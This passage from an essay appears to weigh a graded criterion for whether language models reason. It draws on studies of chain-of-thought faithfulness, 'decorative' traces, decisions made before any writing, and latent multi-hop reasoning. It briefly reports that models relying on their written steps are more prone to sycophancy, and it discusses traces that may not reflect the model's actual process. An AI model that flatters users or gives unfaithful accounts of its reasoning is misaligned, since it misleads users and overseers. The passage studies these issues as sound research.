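| Dependence | Change a premise that matters, and look for the states that carry the change | The answer stays the same, or nothing between premise and answer carries the change |
| Control | Alter an intermediate state but leave the question alone | The answer stays the same or changes in an unrelated way |
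| Range | Pose new problems with new names and numbers, and add irrelevant remarks | Success disappears on the new problems, or the remarks change the answers |
| Correction | Offer a counterexample or a chance to check, without giving the answer away | The system does no better than guessing, repeats its errors, or gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones |

The experimenter has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones, because a system that abandons any answer when challenged isn't correcting itself. Language models are at risk of doing this. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that the models whose answers depended most on their written steps were also more prone to sycophancy, or going along with whatever the user seems to think.

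A test of dependence must account for when the model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) estimated, after each written step, how likely the model was to give each answer. The model typically moved between tentative answers until it switched to a stable one, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the model at the switch shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. These results are compatible with dependence, because the steps before the switch may have carried the information from the premises. But an experimenter who altered only the late steps would wrongly conclude that the whole trace had no effect on the answer.

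Sometimes the model seems to decide before it writes anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined how models choose whether to use a tool (an outside program). A simple classifier could identify the choice from a model's internal activity with high confidence, in some cases before the first word of the trace. When the researchers pushed this activity towards the opposite choice, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace often justified the new choice.

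These results are strong evidence that those models chose before they wrote out their deliberation. But they had already read the question, and may have used it to reach the choice through internal states that they didn't write out. A person who sees at once that she needs a calculator may also have reasoned her way to that conclusion. To test whether the models reasoned before writing, an experimenter would have to change a relevant detail of the question and see whether the early choice changed too.

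### Five cases

The table applies the conditions to a person and four machines.

| Case | Dependence | Control | Range | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with belief bias | Strong for some conclusions, weak for others | Likely | Partial | Likely, with a counterexample |
| Stored table of answers | No | No | Only what someone has stored | No |
| Theorem prover | Yes | Yes | Everything in its formal language | Leaves dead ends, but can't doubt its premises |
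| Model with a decorative trace | Not through the trace | Not through the trace | Unknown | Unknown |
| Model that takes unwritten steps | Yes, in some tasks | Yes, in some tasks | Limited | Little evidence |

#### A student with belief bias

The results of Evans and colleagues show how much the premises mattered to the people they tested. In the first experiment, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38 percentage points when the conclusions were unbelievable, but accepted both equally often when the conclusions were believable. In the two later experiments, the differences for believable conclusions were 20 and 24 points. These are group averages, so to measure the difference for one student, an experimenter would have to give her many syllogisms.

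Suppose she is typical, and accepts the argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The experimenter can test whether she corrects errors by asking her to imagine that the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. If she withdraws her answer and then looks for similar possibilities in the next syllogism, she has learned to correct a type of error. If she withdraws only this answer, she may simply be following the hint. Either way, she reasons about syllogisms, but less well when she already believes the conclusion. The criterion describes her ability across the domain, so she still counts as a reasoner when she gets one wrong.

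#### A stored table of answers

A partial table fails when someone asks a question that isn't in it. Block's complete table has no such gaps, so only dependence and control can exclude it. Excluding it on those grounds is hard because a machine that searches a table also passes through states, such as its current place in the index, and if someone moves it to another row, it gives the answer stored there.

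The difference shows up across several related questions. Suppose a system correctly names Peru's capital, gives the name's first letter, and says whether the city is on the coast. If the system works these answers out, some state in it represents Lima as the capital, and replacing Lima with Cusco in that state should change all three answers. In the table, each question has its own row, so changing one row changes only one answer, and no state serves as a belief about Peru. If the table instead stored the capital once and the other rows referred to it, it would begin to qualify as reasoning.

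#### A theorem prover

An automated theorem prover derives new statements from its premises until it reaches the theorem or has nothing left to derive. If a premise is removed, the prover can no longer derive the conclusions that depended on it, and it will work on any problem stated in its formal language. Within that language it reasons to a very high degree, whether or not it knows what its symbols refer to.

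A standard prover is excellent at working out what follows from its premises, but it does badly at what Harman thought reasoning was mostly about. Given the $450 coffees, it derives the $900 bill and cannot detect that you misread the menu. Lawrence and Maasch point out that some formal systems can take conclusions back. Such a system might conclude that Pip can fly because Pip is a bird, then withdraw this on learning that Pip is a penguin. It could also withdraw the price of the coffee if it had a rule for when to reject a menu price.

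#### A model with a decorative trace

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the trace at a time to see whether the answer changed. It also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether that was enough to produce the same answer. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed its verdict 0.1% of the time, and a single sentence was enough 98% of the time. For one review containing the words "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several steps, any one of which would have led to "negative". With OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks.

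The most puzzling results came from Kimi-K2.5, which solved 2% of a set of school maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out steps. Yet deleting any one step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* calls this "scaffolding" and concludes that the structure of the trace helps but the content doesn't. That conclusion is premature, because written solutions repeat information. If one sentence works out that the eggs cost $24 and the next subtracts $24 from $50, the $24 is still there after the first sentence is deleted. To test whether the content matters, the experimenter would have to change the $24 everywhere it appears. The score used by Zhao and colleagues partly addresses this problem because it can detect steps that act as a backup.

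GPT-5.4's sentences about the reviews are much more likely to be decoration. They fail the test of control, so they don't show whether the model reasoned. It may have reached its verdict by unwritten steps, or the review may have been too easy to need any. Whether a model passes the test can also depend on the task. Three other models' written steps mattered little on ordinary reviews. They mattered more when a review contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, and deleting one of these steps then changed the models' answers 28% to 35% of the time.

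#### A model that takes unwritten steps

When researchers at Anthropic replaced Texas with California inside a model, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a model that handles pictures as well as text. The model saw a national flag and answered a question about the country's capital, such as which administrative division contains it. This requires going from the flag to the country, then to the capital, then to the region. In 40 such cases, the researchers altered the internal activity that represented the country. Altering the country alone could redirect the final answer, and altering the capital as well gave them better control. They had excluded the final answer when choosing what to alter, so they weren't simply inserting it.

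Some experimental models learn to replace the written trace with a series of internal steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) altered these steps one at a time in two such designs. Different steps had different functions, and a step could influence steps other than the next one. The models' output also began to favour an answer before their internal representations had settled on one. In models like these, an early preference for an answer doesn't prove that the later steps contribute nothing.

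How far a model can reason without writing out its steps is harder to establish, because it may have seen the first and last links of a chain of facts together in its training data. Invented facts remove this possibility. Suppose researchers train a model on the claim that Mara Voss, who doesn't exist, was born in Peru. If the model can then name the capital of her native country without writing anything first, it must have combined the new fact with one it already had. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used this method on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed when both facts were invented.

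The strongest models have since become much better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. But questions about real facts don't rule out recall as well as questions about invented ones do, so the test with two invented facts is still worth repeating on these models. A model that passed would meet the dependence and range requirements, at least for short chains. Correction would remain doubtful if the model had to answer in a single pass, because its fixed number of layers gives it little chance to go back over its work.

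### Objections to a graded criterion

"Limited errors" doesn't specify a number. Any number would be arbitrary, and none would suit every task. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a system with a 5% failure rate will usually fail a task that needs 15 correct steps. If the 5% applies to each step independently, the system completes that task 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% of the time and a two-step task about 90% of the time. Its reasoning is the same in both tasks, so the right limit depends on the system's intended use.

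The criterion still sets a minimum that isn't arbitrary. If a student accepts valid and invalid syllogisms equally often, whatever their subject, her answers don't depend on the premises and she isn't reasoning from them. If she accepts 52% of the valid ones and 48% of the invalid ones, a large enough experiment could show that the premises had some influence. By this criterion she would be reasoning very slightly, and calling her a reasoner without giving the figures would be misleading.

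Another objection is that the criterion takes human thought as the model for all reasoning. The ideas behind it did come from studying people, but the theorem prover does well on three of its conditions. None of the conditions mentions consciousness, a body, human patterns of error, or language. Lawrence and Maasch cite evidence from neuroscience that even people may not need language for deduction or mathematics. The human influence is greater in the tests, because people decide which changes to a problem are irrelevant. A model might use a pattern in the wording that really is informative, and we would mark it wrong. That is a reason to choose tests in which a rule or calculation settles the right answer.

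Masley (2026) sensibly argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that human terms mislead when they imply that a machine has abilities it lacks, but that avoiding them is also misleading if it implies the machine can't do something it can. Nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals once did, and "computer" used to be a job title. Masley adds that he can still think even though he can't think as Einstein could.

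A concept can come in degrees without being too vague to be useful, as temperature does. Unlike a temperature reading, though, the criterion's four conditions don't combine into one score. The theorem prover is better than the student at deduction but worse at noticing a suspicious menu, and a general ranking of the two wouldn't mean much. An experimenter can instead give a profile that states the domain, how the system did on each condition, and how she tested it.

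A graded standard can also lead to definite conclusions. In 2024, eggsyntax called the generality of language models a matter of degree and was unsure how general they were, partly because they did badly at block-rearranging puzzles with disguised wording. The later summary *General Reasoning in LLMs* says that several of the strongest arguments against general reasoning no longer held for newer models. eggsyntax now considers the question answered and sees no fundamental limitation in the models' design that would stop them from reaching human-level ability at most cognitive tasks.

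If the word "reasoning" causes so much trouble, perhaps we should drop it and name particular abilities. eggsyntax was inclined to do this eventually, and Højer prefers "inference". Naming the ability is usually better for a technical result, because "it followed chains of four premises, with invented names, 95% of the time" is more informative than "it reasons".

But even with the more specific terms, if someone reports that a model can do four-step deduction, we still need to know whether it deduced the answers or remembered them, and we would use the same four conditions to find out. People would also keep drawing conclusions from the old word. Masley observes that people who say AI can't really think tend to infer that it can't discover anything new or handle unfamiliar cases. Those are predictions about range, and a criterion lets us test them.

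### Reporting the evidence

Researchers can make claims about reasoning easier to judge by reporting what kind of evidence they have. Nwadike and colleagues propose three levels:

- Level 0: only the final answers, such as a benchmark score.
- Level 1: a trace as well, which nobody has tested.
- Level 2: a trace whose steps someone has checked for correctness.

For Level 2 they suggest two figures. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps per trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces with no incorrect step. Suppose a model writes two solutions, one with four correct steps out of four and the other with nine out of ten. Its step validity rate is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 95%, but its verified solution rate is only 50%. Reporting both shows whether a model makes rare slips or goes badly wrong. A strict test like that applied by Valmeekam and colleagues to their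 maze records gives only the verified solution rate.

Nwadike and colleagues also recommend measuring faithfulness by reporting how often the answer changes as expected when the experimenter alters a step that ought to matter. This measures control directly. They also suggest limiting how much a model may write, measuring its accuracy at several limits, and averaging the results. This rewards systems that reach the answer quickly, but Block's table would get 100% because it needs no steps. Testing whether harder problems need more steps would give more useful evidence of reasoning.

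The levels suit models that write out their work. A model that takes all its steps internally would stay at Level 0, even if researchers had tested its internal states thoroughly. Nwadike and colleagues defend the focus on traces by pointing out that outsiders usually can't examine the internals of leading models. They also ask benchmark designers to release a program that generates new problems, with some settings held back, which would help test range.

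Lawrence and Maasch offer a 23-item checklist that covers the system itself in more detail. Researchers should say where the system's evidence comes from, what it keeps in memory, how it selects each step, and whether it learned its rules or someone supplied them. They should explain how errors could arise and how to detect an invalid step. They should measure the quality of the process separately from the quality of the output, and say whether anything guarantees that the trace reflects the process. The last item is to avoid exaggerated claims, especially in titles, abstracts and marketing.

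This is useful whether or not one accepts that reasoning requires exact rules, except for the items about exact execution. A researcher using the graded criterion could answer those items by reporting how often the system departs from its rules and whether it recovers. Lawrence and Maasch would also like companies to stop using the word "reasoning" for processes without process validity. Under the graded criterion, a company could keep the word if it also named the domain and the tests.

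### When reliable output is enough

Højer acknowledges that some people may feel that seeming to reason is enough if it leads to more correct outputs. For many purposes they are right. A spam filter, for example, only needs to catch spam. Guarantees about the process are also unnecessary when someone can check the answer independently, although Lawrence and Maasch hold that any field that needs correct answers needs such guarantees. A mathematician can rely on a proof that Lean has verified even if the system that found it was guessing.

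Reasoning matters more when answers are hard to check and new cases may differ from those in the test. A table of last year's tax questions is no help after the law changes, but a system that works from the rules can apply the new ones. Even then, the buyer needs the system to be reliable. A system that reasons but completes only 46% of its 15-step tasks shouldn't file tax returns without supervision.

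Someone who needs the reasons for a decision has to ask for more than either. Some regulations require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a bank that refuses a loan can't meet that requirement by passing on a trace that nobody has tested for faithfulness.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* gives an example in which an assistant writes 11 steps about a 61-year-old man who has fallen ill after a heart procedure. One step mentions a raised count of a certain white blood cell. Across 486 medical questions, deleting any single step changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6 less than 2% of the time. The model can still use the blood count after that step is deleted, because the count is also in the question, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the count is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A doctor who suspects a laboratory error should change the result in the question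 and run the model again.
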